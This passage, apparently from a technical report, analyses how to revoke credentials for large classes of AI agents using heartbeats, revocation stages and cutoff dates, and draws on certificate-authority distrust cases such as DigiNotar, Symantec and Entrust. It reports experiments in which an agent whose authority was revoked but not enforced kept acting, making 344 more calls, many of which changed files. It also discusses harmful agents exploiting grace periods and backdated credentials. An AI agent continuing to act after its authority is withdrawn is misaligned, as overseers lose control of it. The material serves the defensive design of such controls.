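Suppose the hypothetical developer's v1 issuer sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds, and all 400,000 agents on v1 must present a recent one. If the issuer stops sending heartbeats, every verifier that enforces this requirement will refuse the agents within about 40 seconds. This includes verifiers the developer doesn't know about, if they already have the issuer's public key. No certificate list or token service described so far reaches unknown verifiers this quickly.

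An outage at the issuer would have the same effect. If its heartbeat service went down for five minutes, all 400,000 agents would lose access after 30 to 40 seconds and stay out of service for more than four minutes. With APKI's one-hour certificates, the same outage would not stop any agents, because each would have at least half an hour left on its certificate. An attacker could also shut down the whole class by blocking the heartbeats, without stealing any keys.

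A longer freshness window would make outages less damaging, but it would also slow revocation. With a ten-minute window, the agents would survive a five-minute outage but could also keep working for ten minutes after a deliberate shutdown. Running several heartbeat servers in different places would make outages rarer without lengthening the window, but each server would need a copy of the signing key or access to it.

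That key would be more valuable than an ordinary parent's, because a thief could use it to keep supplying the whole class with heartbeats after the developer tried to cut the class off. The thief could not impersonate an agent without that agent's own key, but operators who wanted to keep using v1 would need only the heartbeats. The developer would then have to reach every verifier after all.

Heartbeats are also poorly suited to removing one agent from a large class. Deochake proposes that the parent stop sending them to the unwanted child while still sending them to its siblings. But the signed message is the same for every child, so the excluded agent could get a copy from any of the others, which would be easy in a class of 400,000. The issuer would still need ordinary revocation for individual agents.

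Restarting the heartbeats, like lifting a certificate issuer's suspension, would bring back the harmful agents along with the harmless ones. Each credential is tied to one parent's heartbeat key, so the developer would have to reissue credentials under a different parent to bring back only the agents it had cleared.

The delivery system would also be larger than anything in the experiment. A heartbeat is 168 bytes, so sending one to 400,000 agents every 10 seconds would require about 6.7 MB a second. That is a modest amount of data, but Deochake measured verification for at most 10,000 agents and did not test delivery to more than that on real networks.

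Like letting certificates expire, stopping the heartbeats works only if the issuer cooperates. Otherwise each verifier would have to distrust the issuer's key separately.

### When revocation is complete

An operator who has revoked a class of agents needs to know when they have actually stopped. Liu and colleagues, whose experiment left half of the gateways accepting revoked authority, divide the process into six stages:

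1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. The issuer's system queues a notice.
3. A receiving server acknowledges the notice.
4. The server checks the notice and stores it.
5. Every gateway starts refusing the revoked authority and confirms this.
6. No revoked action takes effect during a set observation period.

The first four stages of that experiment would have produced the same records whether or not the gateways had begun to refuse calls. Acknowledgement and storage of a revocation therefore cannot prove that the agents have stopped. The share of calls that got through depended on how many the researchers had assigned to the disconnected gateways, so it does not estimate how often revocation fails in practice.

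Liu and colleagues repeated the test with a live agent that chose each step after seeing the result of the previous one. They revoked its authority after its first tool call. In 20 runs where the revocation notice was delivered normally, the agent attempted 31 more calls and the gateways refused them all. In 20 runs where the notice was stored but not passed on to the gateways, the agent made 344 more calls, and 145 of them changed files or a database. An agent whose calls are not refused can continue its task, so an incomplete revocation can allow far more calls than the agent would attempt after a successful one.

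Heartbeats should prevent this kind of failure, although neither paper tested the combination. A gateway that received no updates would refuse the agent once the last heartbeat became too old. It would have to check the heartbeat at every call, because a gateway that reused the result of an earlier check would be as out of date as those in the experiment.

### Work already accepted

A credential check cannot stop an action that a service has already accepted. If an agent schedules a bank payment for the next morning and loses its credential that evening, the payment will still go out unless the bank cancels it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) makes this point about submitted requests in general and adds that revocation cannot recall information someone has already received.

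Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, tested the problem with a program that scheduled an action before its controller tried to stop it. In two tests, the controller only cancelled the task and received confirmation, but the action still took effect. In a third test, withdrawing the authority behind the task prevented the program from gaining new permissions, but the scheduled action still went through. The action failed only when the service responsible for carrying it out had its own block on the withdrawn authority. This held in four tests, including one in which the system restarted after the block. These were small tests on one machine with simulated actions, so they show how the failure happens but not how common it is.

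To stop the pending work of a whole class, a service would have to record who issued the credential used for each job. A bank that revoked the v1 issuer could then find and hold the payments v1 agents had scheduled. It would also hold payments from the harmless agents in the class, including wages and rent due the next day. The bank might reasonably release small payments to familiar recipients and examine the rest.

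Shared programs make it harder to decide what to stop. Zhu and Wang describe a worker program that performs jobs for two authorities, one of which has been withdrawn. Shutting down the worker would also end the legitimate jobs, but leaving it running could let the withdrawn authority's jobs continue as if they belonged to the other. They let a job continue only if the remaining authority is sufficient by itself and the system formally transfers the job to it.

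Some outside services offer no way to look up pending jobs, block them or confirm that they have ended. For those services, Zhu and Wang's system reports the outcome as indeterminate, however long the operator waits.

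## The removal of DigiNotar in 2011

Agent credentials are too new to show what happens when someone revokes a large class of them that thousands of organisations depend on, but website certificates have a longer record. In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued false certificates. Browser makers responded by rejecting every certificate from the company, including tens of thousands that its customers were using legitimately. DigiNotar went bankrupt within a month of the break-in becoming public.

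### How the false certificates worked

Fox-IT, a Dutch security company, investigated the break-in for DigiNotar and then for the Dutch interior ministry. *Black Tulip*, Fox-IT's final report (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), found that the intruder reached DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June 2011 and the network that contained its CA servers on 1 July. The first false certificate dates from 10 July. DigiNotar noticed the false certificates on 19 July, after staff repaired an automatic check that compared its certificates with its office records. On 19, 21 and 27 July, it revoked the ones it could find. It believed the incident was over by the end of the month and did not tell Mozilla or the Dutch government.

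DigiNotar had missed a certificate that was valid for Gmail and Google's other services. An attacker used it against people in Iran:

1. Someone tried to open a Google page. The attacker redirected them to a false site, probably by planting wrong addresses in the servers that look up website names.
2. The false site presented the certificate, and the browser found a valid chain to DigiNotar's root.
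3. Many browsers also asked DigiNotar's OCSP server about the certificate. DigiNotar did not know the certificate existed and so had not revoked it, and the server answered "good".
4. The browser treated the site as genuine, and the attacker could collect the person's password and read their email.

The server returned this response 654,313 times between 30 July and 29 August, to 298,140 different IP addresses. About 95% of the requests came from Iran. Hoogstraaten and colleagues consider the number of addresses only a very rough guide to the number of victims, because several people can share an address, one person can use several, and some older browsers never sent the server a request.

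Large-scale use of the false Google certificate began on 4 August. On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted a warning that Chrome had shown, because Chrome had an extra check for Google's own certificates. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next evening. It had earlier revoked only the false certificates it knew about, which left this one, the most harmful, in use for another month. If DigiNotar had alerted browser makers on 19 July and they had rejected the whole issuer at once, up-to-date browsers would have refused the certificate before large-scale use began.

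### Why nobody could list them all

Hoogstraaten and colleagues identified 531 false certificates bearing 53 different names, including Google, Skype, Facebook and the CIA. They describe the list as incomplete.

Revoking a certificate required its serial number, and the investigators had serial numbers for only 333 of the 531 certificates. The other 198 appeared only in logs, which recorded the name on each certificate but not its serial number. DigiNotar's databases also contained 236 serial numbers that matched no known certificate. Of these, 203 came from the same server as the 198 log entries, so the two groups probably overlapped, but nobody could match the numbers to the entries. Some of the numbers may have come from software errors or abandoned requests. DigiNotar revoked all 236 as a precaution.

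Even if every number had matched, the list might have been incomplete. The intruder had full control of the servers that kept the logs and had deleted database records. Hoogstraaten and colleagues point out that the intruder could have copied the records, issued more certificates and then restored the copy, which would have removed all trace of the new certificates.

The CA software may also have been able to produce a second certificate with the same serial number and dates as a genuine one but a different public key. Revoking that number would disable the genuine certificate too. Because such a duplicate could carry a date from before the break-in, browsers could not safely accept every certificate with an earlier date. According to a comment under Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011), Firefox let users click past the warning for older certificates, but not for those issued after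 1 July.

On 1 September DigiNotar followed Fox-IT's advice and reversed the rule on its OCSP server, which now answered "revoked" for any serial number missing from the office records. The server could then reject false certificates that nobody had found yet. But this did not protect people whose browsers never queried the server, or whose browsers accepted certificates when an attacker blocked the query. A false certificate with the serial number of a genuine one would also still have passed. Only the browser makers could close these gaps, by distrusting DigiNotar.

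Mozilla gave three reasons for removing DigiNotar completely: the number of false certificates was unknown, DigiNotar had kept quiet for six weeks, and attackers were already using the certificates. After a break-in at Comodo, another CA, earlier that year, Mozilla had blocked only the false certificates because Comodo detected and contained the problem and reported it immediately. Fox-IT found the same intruder's signature at both companies, but Mozilla treated them differently because it could rely more on Comodo to report and contain the damage.

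Some readers objected that Mozilla was punishing innocent customers without a fair hearing. Daniel Veditz, a Mozilla developer, replied that nobody knew enough to block only the false certificates, and that leaving DigiNotar in place would endanger many more people than removing it would harm. His argument is strong here because a CA that browsers trust can vouch for any website, so the false certificates threatened people who had never dealt with DigiNotar. It would be weaker for an agent issuer whose credentials worked at only a few companies, because those companies could judge the risk for themselves.

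Removing DigiNotar took more than one attempt. Mozilla first deleted its root, but a DigiNotar certificate could still be accepted if another CA had also signed for DigiNotar. On 6 September, Mozilla therefore explicitly blocked the root and several intermediates, according to its *Additional protection against fraudulent DigiNotar certificates* (2011). Redmondmag's *Microsoft Releases Fix for Flawed DDL Update* (2011) reports that some versions of a Microsoft update left out certificates that Microsoft had blocked earlier. The corrected update blocked 11 more DigiNotar certificates.

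### The government branch

DigiNotar also issued certificates under PKIoverheid, the Dutch government's own certificate system. These chained through a separate intermediate to a root that belonged to the Dutch state. The government's computer emergency team, Govcert, told Mozilla that DigiNotar issued them independently of its other certificates and that the intruder had not compromised them. Mozilla agreed to exempt them from the removal.

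That assurance lasted only a few days. *Evaluatie van de rijkscrisisorganisatie tijdens de DigiNotar-crisis*, a review by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Veiligheid en Justitie), describes a call on 30 August in which DigiNotar told Govcert that the break-in affected only its own-brand certificates. On 2 September Fox-IT reported that it could not rule out false government certificates as well. That night the interior minister withdrew the government's trust in DigiNotar and announced that the state had taken over its certificate systems. Mozilla then dropped the exemption.

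Fox-IT never identified a false government certificate. The minister, Piet Hein Donner, told parliament that even 2% uncertainty was enough to treat the certificates as wholly unreliable, according to the record of the Tweede Kamer (2011), its lower house. The evidence differed between DigiNotar's issuers:

| Issuers | What Fox-IT found | Fox-IT's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Own-brand and professional bodies | 531 false certificates from six issuers on two servers | Remove |
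| Government | Intruder had reached the server; two unexplained serial numbers; no confirmed false certificate | Remove |
| Card payments in shops (CCV) | Intruder had reached the server; signing key reportedly inactive | Could remain trusted |

The payment issuer escaped because control of its server was not enough to sign a certificate. The signing keys were in a separate hardware device, and staff had to activate each one with a smartcard. DigiNotar said that the payment issuer's card had been in a vault throughout the break-in. An intruder on the network could not have moved the card, but Fox-IT had only DigiNotar's statement that it was there. DigiNotar had no such evidence for the other keys. Several of its issuers had been signing new revocation lists automatically, which proved that their keys were active and available for misuse.

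A software error can also block a branch that was meant to be spared. Ubuntu's first fix accidentally blocked one of the Dutch state's two roots, according to Launchpad's *Remove the exemptions for the Staat der Nederlanden root*. The Dutch government feared that browser makers would deliberately reject every certificate under the state's roots, whichever company had issued it. Inspectie Veiligheid en Justitie gives this fear as one reason why the government took over DigiNotar's systems.

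### One more week for the Netherlands

On 29 August Microsoft removed two DigiNotar roots from the list of issuers that Windows trusts. *More on Microsoft's response to the DigiNotar compromise* (Forstrom, 2011) states that this protected users of Windows Vista and later versions, and that every false certificate known to Microsoft depended on one of those roots. Microsoft then prepared an update that would block all of DigiNotar's issuers, including a government one, and would also cover Windows XP and Server 2003 (Microsoft, 2011).

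Dutch officials were most worried about connections between machines. A person who sees a certificate warning can sometimes click past it or telephone instead, but a program may stop working. In *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2011), a letter to parliament dated 5 September, the Dutch government warned that a sudden block could cut automated links between networks and seriously disrupt the exchange of data. Officials expected trouble with taxes, court documents, the population register, benefits, student finance and police systems. They had already established that payments, Schiphol airport and the railways were not affected.

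The Dutch government asked Microsoft to delay the update, and on 5 September Microsoft agreed to wait a week in the Netherlands. The update was automatic everywhere else from 6 September. In the Netherlands it was optional until 13 September, so that organisations could replace their certificates first.

Each organisation had to arrange its own replacements. Officials thought that a central scheme would create an enormous bureaucracy, and they did not want to decide who should go first. The remaining CAs served customers in order of application, while Logius, the government's digital services agency, watched for bottlenecks. Progress varied widely:

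| Service | What happened |
|---|---|
| DigiD, the public's login for government services | The government declared it safe for existing users on 6 September |
| Lawyers | With about 13,000 certificates to replace, they went back to exchanging documents with the courts on paper |
| Municipalities | About 29% of the smaller ones were not ready on 12 September; seven teams of specialists were set up to help |
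| Tax office | It blocked Microsoft's automatic update by hand to gain more time |
| Taxi computers | Their introduction slipped by about six months because they were to use DigiNotar certificates |

The Dutch government reported on 16 September that the automatic update had caused only limited disruption, including problems with online services in a few municipalities. Nobody knows how much would have failed on 6 September, so this does not prove that the delay was necessary. But if more than a quarter of the smaller municipalities were still unprepared after almost a week of urgent work, an immediate block would probably have done more damage.

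The delay also left Dutch users of Windows XP unprotected for another week unless they installed the update themselves. The government had seen no sign that anyone was using false certificates against people in the Netherlands, and people in Iran received the update on time. Microsoft could therefore give DigiNotar's customers more time without leaving the known victims exposed. This would be harder with agents. If a bank kept accepting an issuer's credentials for a week so that payroll agents could switch to another issuer, harmful agents with credentials from the same issuer could also keep using the bank.

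Replacing the certificates took much longer than a week. *De zaak 'DigiNotar'*, a government audit, found that the government knew too little about how many of its certificates were in use and of what kind. DigiNotar revoked the government certificates and those for legally binding signatures on 28 September. Even then, the land registry, notaries and bailiffs relied on special measures to keep exchanging data, according to a letter of 6 October from the Dutch government (2011). Most of the remaining public certificates were revoked on 1 November. The tax office kept some of its DigiNotar certificates after that, with extra security measures.

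### When an agent issuer's list is reliable enough

At DigiNotar the issuer had failed, while most of the certificate holders had done nothing wrong. If instead one of the hypothetical developer's 400,000 agents on v1 attacks a bank and the v1 issuer is secure, the issuer's records are still reliable, so the developer can revoke that agent alone. It might still revoke the rest because they could share the fault, but the DigiNotar case would not be a reason to do so.

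If an intruder took over the v1 issuer instead, the developer could revoke individual certificates only if it could prove that its list was complete. DigiNotar's failures suggest three requirements:

- **A log the intruder cannot change.** Hoogstraaten and colleagues recommend keeping important logs on a separate server, possibly behind a connection that carries data only one way.
- **A hash of every certificate.** A false certificate with a copied serial number would have a different public key and therefore a different hash.
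- **An independent check on the signing key.** If the hardware that held the key counted its signatures, a count of 400,600 against 400,000 log entries would reveal 600 missing certificates. Offline records of when staff activated the key would be weaker evidence, but could rule out misuse while it was inactive.

If the developer had stored a reliable list of its genuine certificates' hashes elsewhere before the break-in, verifiers could accept only the certificates on that list. The developer might then not need to find the false certificates, because verifiers would refuse all of them and every genuine agent could keep working. At 32 bytes each, 400,000 hashes would take up 12.8 MB. But the verifiers would need software that used such a list.

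This method suits certificates that last for months. APKI certificates last one hour by default, so every certificate on the list would soon expire. If another issuer was ready to supply new certificates, it would be simpler to reject the old issuer, because agents already have to fetch new certificates frequently. Waiting for the false certificates to expire would not be safe, because an intruder who controls an issuer may be able to choose their dates. The false Google certificate was valid for two years. Verifiers could refuse any certificate with a lifetime of more than an hour, but an intruder might have prepared one-hour certificates that only become valid a month later.

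To also spare the 600,000 agents on v2, the developer would have to show that the intruder could not have used the v2 signing key. A separate issuer for v2 would not be enough, since DigiNotar's government branch lost trust despite having its own intermediate and a different root. The strongest evidence would be that the key was in separate hardware, under different administrators and on a network the intruder never reached. The v2 issuer's log would also have to account for every certificate, and someone other than the developer should check the evidence.

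An issuer would have little time to gather this evidence after a break-in. Fox-IT took three days to cast doubt on the government branch and almost a year to publish its final report. If the issuer had not already kept separate records, it probably could not justify an exemption while verifiers were deciding whether to reject it.

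## The phased removal of Symantec and Entrust

Browser makers cut off DigiNotar, a fairly small CA that an intruder had taken over, within days. Symantec was one of the largest CAs on the web, and the complaint against it was careless supervision. Removing it immediately would have broken many websites, so Chrome and Firefox planned to remove it in stages during 2018. They treated Entrust more gently in 2024, letting existing certificates work until they expired. Both methods sort certificates by date, which affects a website certificate that lasts a year very differently from an agent certificate that lasts an hour.

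### Why Google lost confidence in Symantec

Symantec ran CAs under several brands, including VeriSign, Thawte, GeoTrust and RapidSSL. In January 2017, a post on a Mozilla discussion list drew attention to questionable certificates from these CAs. According to Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known for some time about security weaknesses at those organisations. It was Symantec's second such incident in two years.

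In *Final Decision by Google on Symantec*, Markham (2017) forwarded Google's messages about the case to Mozilla's list. Symantec first reported 127 suspect certificates, but as Google's engineers asked more questions, the number rose to at least 30,000, issued over several years. The engineers complained that Symantec revealed the extent of the problem only in response to specific questions. Mozilla had given a similar reason for removing DigiNotar.

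Symantec's size made it much harder to remove. In January 2015 it had issued more than 30% of all valid website certificates. In Firefox's usage data, Symantec accounted for 42% of certificate checks, although Google warned that this overstated the likely disruption because busy sites were counted many times. Google's engineers expected that immediate removal would send site owners rushing to other CAs. Until the owners had new certificates, visitors would see so many warnings that they might learn to ignore them.

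### Two dates in 2018

Google's first proposal, in March 2017, was to shorten the certificate lifetime that Chrome would accept from Symantec, from 33 months to nine over several releases. By July it had settled on two steps instead:

1. From about 17 April 2018, Chrome 66 would refuse Symantec certificates issued before 1 June 2016.
2. From about 23 October 2018, Chrome 70 would refuse every certificate from Symantec's old systems, whatever its date.

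The dividing date came from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs in which CAs record the certificates they issue, so that site owners can find certificates in their names that they never requested. As Markham explained, Symantec had been required to log all its certificates since 1 June 2016. Older ones might not appear in any log. Because nobody outside Symantec could be sure of seeing them all, Chrome stopped trusting them first.

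Markham had wanted this step by December 2017. Google decided against December and January because many companies avoid changing their systems around the end of the year. The old certificates therefore kept working in Chrome for 15 months after the problem became public. Google accepted this risk to give site owners time, but said it would act sooner if it learned of further dangers.

Some customers had to replace their certificates twice. Symantec was selling its certificate business to another CA, DigiCert, which was due to start issuing from new systems on 1 December 2017. A site that got a replacement from Symantec's old systems before then would need another before Chrome 70. Customers would have had less work if the new issuer had been ready before the browser makers asked them to move.

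Chrome carried out the first step on schedule in April 2018, as SecurityWeek reported. Mozilla took the same step in Firefox 60 and planned the second for Firefox 63 in October, but postponed it to Firefox 64. Mozilla's *Delaying Further Symantec TLS Certificate Distrust* explains that well over 10,000 of the million most popular sites still had certificates that would stop working. DigiCert was offering free replacements, but some owners seemed unaware of the deadline and others were apparently waiting for it. Mozilla acknowledged that the delay increased the risk to users but thought blocking so many sites would be worse.

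The Register (2018) said Mozilla's figure seemed high, because the security researcher Scott Helme had found only 1,139 sites in an audit in late September. The difference matters when judging whether the delay was necessary. But even by Helme's count, over a thousand sites were unprepared more than a year after browser makers had published their plans.

Deleting the roots took even longer. Mozilla kept ten of them in its software until an update in December 2020, according to its *CA/Additional Trust Changes*.

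### Rejecting a root but keeping issuers under it

Apple and Google ran their own intermediate issuers under Symantec's roots. Nobody had questioned how they ran them, but removing the roots completely would have disabled these issuers too. Markham (2017), in *Mozilla’s Plan for Symantec Roots*, counted seven Apple intermediates and one belonging to Google. He considered a year far too short for the companies to move. Some products might accept only certificates that led to a Symantec root, and the companies might also have to test large numbers of devices with any new root.

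To spare them, Mozilla considered temporarily trusting the eight intermediates directly, as if they were roots, but feared that the arrangement would become permanent. It preferred to keep three Symantec roots in Firefox and add code that rejected all certificates under them except those from certain issuers.

Chrome used a similar exception. Chromium's *Symantec Certificates*, from the open-source project behind Chrome, describes two lists of hashes of public keys, one for Symantec's roots and one for exempted issuers. For a site with a certificate from Apple's issuer, the check works roughly as follows:

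1. Chrome builds the chain from the site's certificate through Apple's intermediate to the Symantec root, and checks the signatures.
2. It computes the hash of each CA's public key and finds the root's hash on the Symantec list.
3. It looks for another key in the chain on the exemption list and finds Apple's.
4. It accepts the certificate if the ordinary checks also succeed. Without an exempted key in the chain, it would have refused.

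A site could not get its chain accepted by adding a copy of Apple's certificate, because Apple's key must also have signed the certificate below it.

The lists identify keys instead of certificates because several certificates can contain the same key. If another CA signed a new certificate for one of Symantec's root keys, Chrome would still refuse it. This prevents what happened with DigiNotar, whose certificates remained usable after the deletion of its root. Apple could also renew an exempted intermediate's certificate with the same key without waiting for Google to update Chrome. Both browsers also exempted DigiCert's new issuers, which needed a link to the old Symantec roots to work on older devices.

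To qualify as independent, an issuer needed a key that Symantec had never controlled and a current audit of the right kind. Symantec's assurance was not enough. An earlier version of the list, which exempted issuers from a logging rule, included an issuer that Symantec had indicated was run independently by the Japanese phone company NTT DoCoMo. Chromium developers removed it after an investigation found that it was part of Symantec's own service. They also removed an Apple issuer that had passed a general CA audit but not the one for website certificates, and added another Apple issuer after Apple confirmed that it came under the same audited rules and systems as the rest. The missing audit probably explains why Chrome's list has six Apple certificates when Mozilla counted seven intermediates.

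Google had an interest in an exemption that covered its own issuer. But Mozilla, which had no issuer on the list, also exempted Google's, which makes favouritism a less likely explanation. Outsiders could also use the published tests to check the decision.

The same test could apply to agents. Suppose the hypothetical developer has one issuer for each platform, both under its own root, and a bank loses confidence in how the developer protects its keys. If an auditor had confirmed that platform Q's operator created its own key and never shared it, the bank could reject the root but keep accepting Q's key. The 500,000 agents on Q would keep working and the 500,000 on P would stop. If the developer held both keys, Q would fail the test, and so would separate issuers for v1 and v2 if the developer ran both.

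Independent control of a key does not make a model safe. If the fault were in v2, exempting Q would leave 400,000 agents on v2 in service.

Mozilla wanted the exempted companies to get their intermediates signed by more than one CA in future, so that the loss of one root would not disable them. For AI agents, the same arrangement would shut down fewer agents unintentionally but make deliberate revocation harder.

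### Entrust and the log's timestamp

Google and Mozilla decided in 2024 to stop trusting Entrust, another long-established CA, after it repeatedly broke the industry's rules. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures and unmet promises to improve. In *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS*, Wilson (2024) found that Entrust's latest commitments were much the same as those it had made in 2020 and then broken. Entrust's *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024) blamed a misreading of the rules and later errors that it described as unrelated to security.

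Neither browser maker treated Entrust's existing certificates as an immediate danger. Chrome continued to accept those first logged by the end of 11 November 2024, until they expired, and refused later ones. To apply this rule, it relies on a timestamp from a public log:

1. When Entrust prepares a certificate, it submits the contents to a log.
2. The log returns a signed timestamp, which is its promise to publish the entry.
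3. The website presents the timestamp along with the certificate, usually inside it.
4. Chrome checks the log's signature and refuses the certificate if its earliest timestamp is after the cutoff.

A certificate already has a start date, but the CA writes it. After the cutoff, a CA could keep selling certificates by backdating them, for example by signing one in December with a start date in October. CLOSURE's *How to distrust a CA without any certificate errors* (2025) notes that CAs have backdated certificates before to get around a removal. The CA cannot backdate the log's timestamp because it does not have the log's signing key. A dishonest log operator could help it, but outsiders can audit the logs, and browsers could make collusion harder by requiring every timestamp on a certificate to precede the cutoff.

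Mozilla applied its cutoff of 30 November 2024 to the issuance date that the CA itself wrote in each certificate. Ayer argued in *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended* that this gave almost no protection against a dishonest CA. Firefox did not yet require certificates to appear in a log, so a CA could backdate a certificate and keep it out of the logs, and probably nobody would notice. Ayer still thought the cutoff was useful for gradually retiring a careless CA. Browsers already refused certificates valid for more than 398 days, so even a backdated one would expire by 2 January 2026, and Mozilla could then delete the roots without breaking any sites.

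A site could get a new certificate under Entrust's roots just before the deadline and use it for up to 398 days. DigiCert warned that browsers would reject the new version if the site renewed or changed the certificate after the deadline. Customers could keep dealing with Entrust, because it arranged to vet them for SSL.com, a CA that browsers still trusted. SSL.com would issue the certificates and answer to Mozilla for any mistakes.

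Browsers chose different cutoff dates. Apple's was 15 November, so an Entrust certificate issued and logged on 20 November would have worked in Firefox but not in Chrome or under Apple's rules. One participant in Mozilla's discussion warned that a site owner who tested only one browser could wrongly conclude that everything was fine. Companies could override Chrome's cutoff on their own computers by installing an Entrust root as locally trusted.

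CLOSURE reports that the Entrust cutoff caused no unexpected warnings in browsers, unlike Symantec's removal, but gives no figures. Ayer was more worried about mail servers, programming tools and automated clients, many of which use copies of Mozilla's root list in a format with no standard place for a cutoff date. Ayer's survey found that most would ignore the date and keep accepting new Entrust certificates. Some would drop the roots and reject old certificates that Mozilla had meant to keep trusting.

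This would be a serious problem for agents because their verifiers are mostly servers, not browsers. If a bank's software could only mark a root as trusted or not trusted, it could not apply a date cutoff or exempt one issuer under a rejected root. The bank would need to have software that could enforce both rules in place before an emergency.

### Later removals

Chrome used the log timestamp again in 2025 against Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. The 2025 instalment of Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* gives much the same reasons as for Entrust, including compliance failures and a lack of measurable progress. Google announced the decision on 30 May and set the cutoff for the end of July, so customers had two months' notice plus the remaining life of their certificates.

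A more urgent problem arose on 17 October 2026, when a security researcher told Google that eight intermediates of the Indian CA eMudhra had keys made with almost no randomness, so anyone could work out the private keys. An attacker could have used them to impersonate any website, according to Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026). Google added hashes of the eight public keys to the short block list that Chrome downloads, and the block took effect without a browser update or restart. Google then removed one of eMudhra's two roots from Chrome. EconoTimes' *Google to Remove emSign ECC Root CA* (2026) reports eMudhra's initial estimate that about 30,000 certificates needed replacing.

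The other root had no known weak keys beneath it, but Google was not satisfied with eMudhra's answers about its key handling. In *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store*, the Chrome Root Program announced that Chrome would not trust eMudhra certificates first logged after 16 November. This cutoff also limits the damage if another of eMudhra's keys turns out to be weak. An attacker could forge a certificate with an old start date but could not get an old timestamp from an honest log. Forgeries logged before the cutoff would still work, but site owners could find them in the public logs.

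Browsers dropped DigiCert's old roots for a different reason, as part of a planned retirement. According to Security Boulevard's *DigiCert G1 Retirement 2026* (2026), Chrome and Firefox were to stop trusting the first-generation roots on 15 April, which would disable even unexpired certificates that depended on them. DigiCert had already moved most of its customers to newer roots. From July, Chrome also required new DigiCert certificates to come from two particular roots. DigiCert told customers they did not need to act if they used certificates only between programs. A browser's decision stops an agent from using its certificate with a bank's server only if the bank follows the browser's rules.

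In December 2026 Google announced that from 15 March 2027 it intends Chrome to reject any website certificate that depends on a CA key of a widely used type, ECDSA P-256. The change applies to all issuers and covers existing certificates, so affected sites have just over three months to replace them. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) presents this as part of a faster move to cryptography that can withstand quantum computers.

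This resembles a ban on every agent with a certain model label, except that here the verifier can check the attribute for itself. If a CA labeled a P-256 key as another type, the signature check would fail, whereas it still passes when an operator writes "v1" on the certificate of an agent running v2.

| Removal | Reason | What Chrome refuses | What it spares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symantec, April 2018 | Poor oversight | Certificates issued before June 2016 | Newer certificates, until the next stage |
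| Symantec, planned for October 2018 | Poor oversight | Everything from the old systems | Independent issuers and DigiCert's new ones |
| Entrust, November 2024 | Repeated compliance failures | Certificates first logged after the cutoff | Older certificates, until they expire |
| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, August 2025 | Repeated compliance failures | Certificates first logged after the cutoff | Older certificates, until they expire |
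| eMudhra's weak intermediates, October 2026 | Private keys that anyone could work out | Everything under the eight keys | Certificates under its other root |
| eMudhra's remaining root, planned for November 2026 | Doubts about how it handled keys | Certificates first logged after the cutoff | Older certificates, until they expire |
| P-256 CA keys, planned for March 2027 | Move to quantum-resistant cryptography | Everything that depends on such a key | Certificates that depend only on other types of CA key |

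### A cutoff for agents

A cutoff suits a careless issuer because most of the danger is in certificates it has not yet signed. Most of its existing certificates identify their holders correctly, and the cutoff gives those holders time to find another issuer. But an agent that attacks a bank may have a genuine certificate, and if that certificate was issued before the cutoff, the agent can keep using it.

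A harmful agent could keep operating after the cutoff until its certificate expires. Under Sharif's X.509 profile, an agent with a new 365-day certificate could continue for a full year.

With APKI's one-hour certificates, the same rule becomes a shutdown of the whole class. Suppose a bank refuses every certificate that the v1 issuer signs after noon. Agents renew after 30 minutes, so each certificate in use at noon is at most half an hour old. What happens next depends on the agents' software:

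- **If agents switch to each new certificate as soon as they get it,** the bank starts refusing some of them just after noon. Half have stopped by 12:15 and all by 12:30.
- **If agents keep presenting the old certificate until it expires,** they stop between 12:30 and 13:00, just as they would if the issuer stopped renewing.

Agents in the first group lose access sooner because they replace a certificate the bank would accept with one it refuses. Entrust's customers faced the same problem if they renewed after the cutoff, but most had months to prepare.

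Either way, the bank can enforce the cutoff even against an issuer that wants to keep its agents running.

The bank would not need a public log either, if it refused certificates that lasted more than an hour. At 12:20 the issuer could sign a certificate with a start time of 11:59, but it would have to expire by 12:59. Backdating could give an agent less than an extra hour, compared with more than a year for a website. One-hour certificates an intruder had prepared for the following month would also be refused, because they would start after the cutoff. If the bank accepted APKI's maximum lifetime of 24 hours, backdating could keep agents working until noon the next day.

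Logging every certificate would also take a lot of resources, since one million agents that renew every 30 minutes would add 48 million entries a day. A log would still help people find false certificates, but the cutoff would not depend on it.

After a break-in, a verifier can set the cutoff in the past. CLOSURE suggests a date just before the compromise, so that older website certificates remain valid and the verifier refuses any the intruder made. This would have helped at DigiNotar if its certificates had carried reliable timestamps. A past cutoff would not keep agents with one-hour certificates working unless someone noticed the break-in within the hour. If an intruder took the v1 key at 09:00 and the developer found out at noon, every genuine certificate still in use would date from after the theft, so the bank would refuse all 400,000 agents at once.

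A cutoff set a week ahead would give harmless agents time to change issuers, but harmful agents could use the week too. The bank could combine the two approaches, as Chrome did with eMudhra, by blocking the known harmful agents immediately and cutting off their issuer a week later. It would have to block those agents by name, because a block on a serial number would last only until the next renewal. If the issuer was careless enough to give a blocked agent a new name, the bank could not safely wait a week.

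## Revocation by product model in Estonia and at Nikon

Browser makers rejected DigiNotar, Symantec and Entrust because of failures at those issuers. A ban on version v2 would respond to a fault in the product that every agent in the class runs, so it would more closely resemble two earlier cases. In November 2017 Estonia suspended the certificates on 760,000 identity cards because their chips had created weak keys. In September 2025 Nikon announced that it would revoke the certificates of cameras that could be made to sign fake photographs.

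### Weak keys that anyone could recognise

Estonians use their identity cards to log in to online services and to sign documents. The card's chip holds the private keys, and the holder enters a PIN to use them. In 2017 these were RSA keys, which depend on two secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*. The public key contains their product, *N*. Anyone who can recover *p* and *q* from *N* can compute the private key and impersonate the holder, but recovering them would take far too long if the primes were large and randomly chosen.

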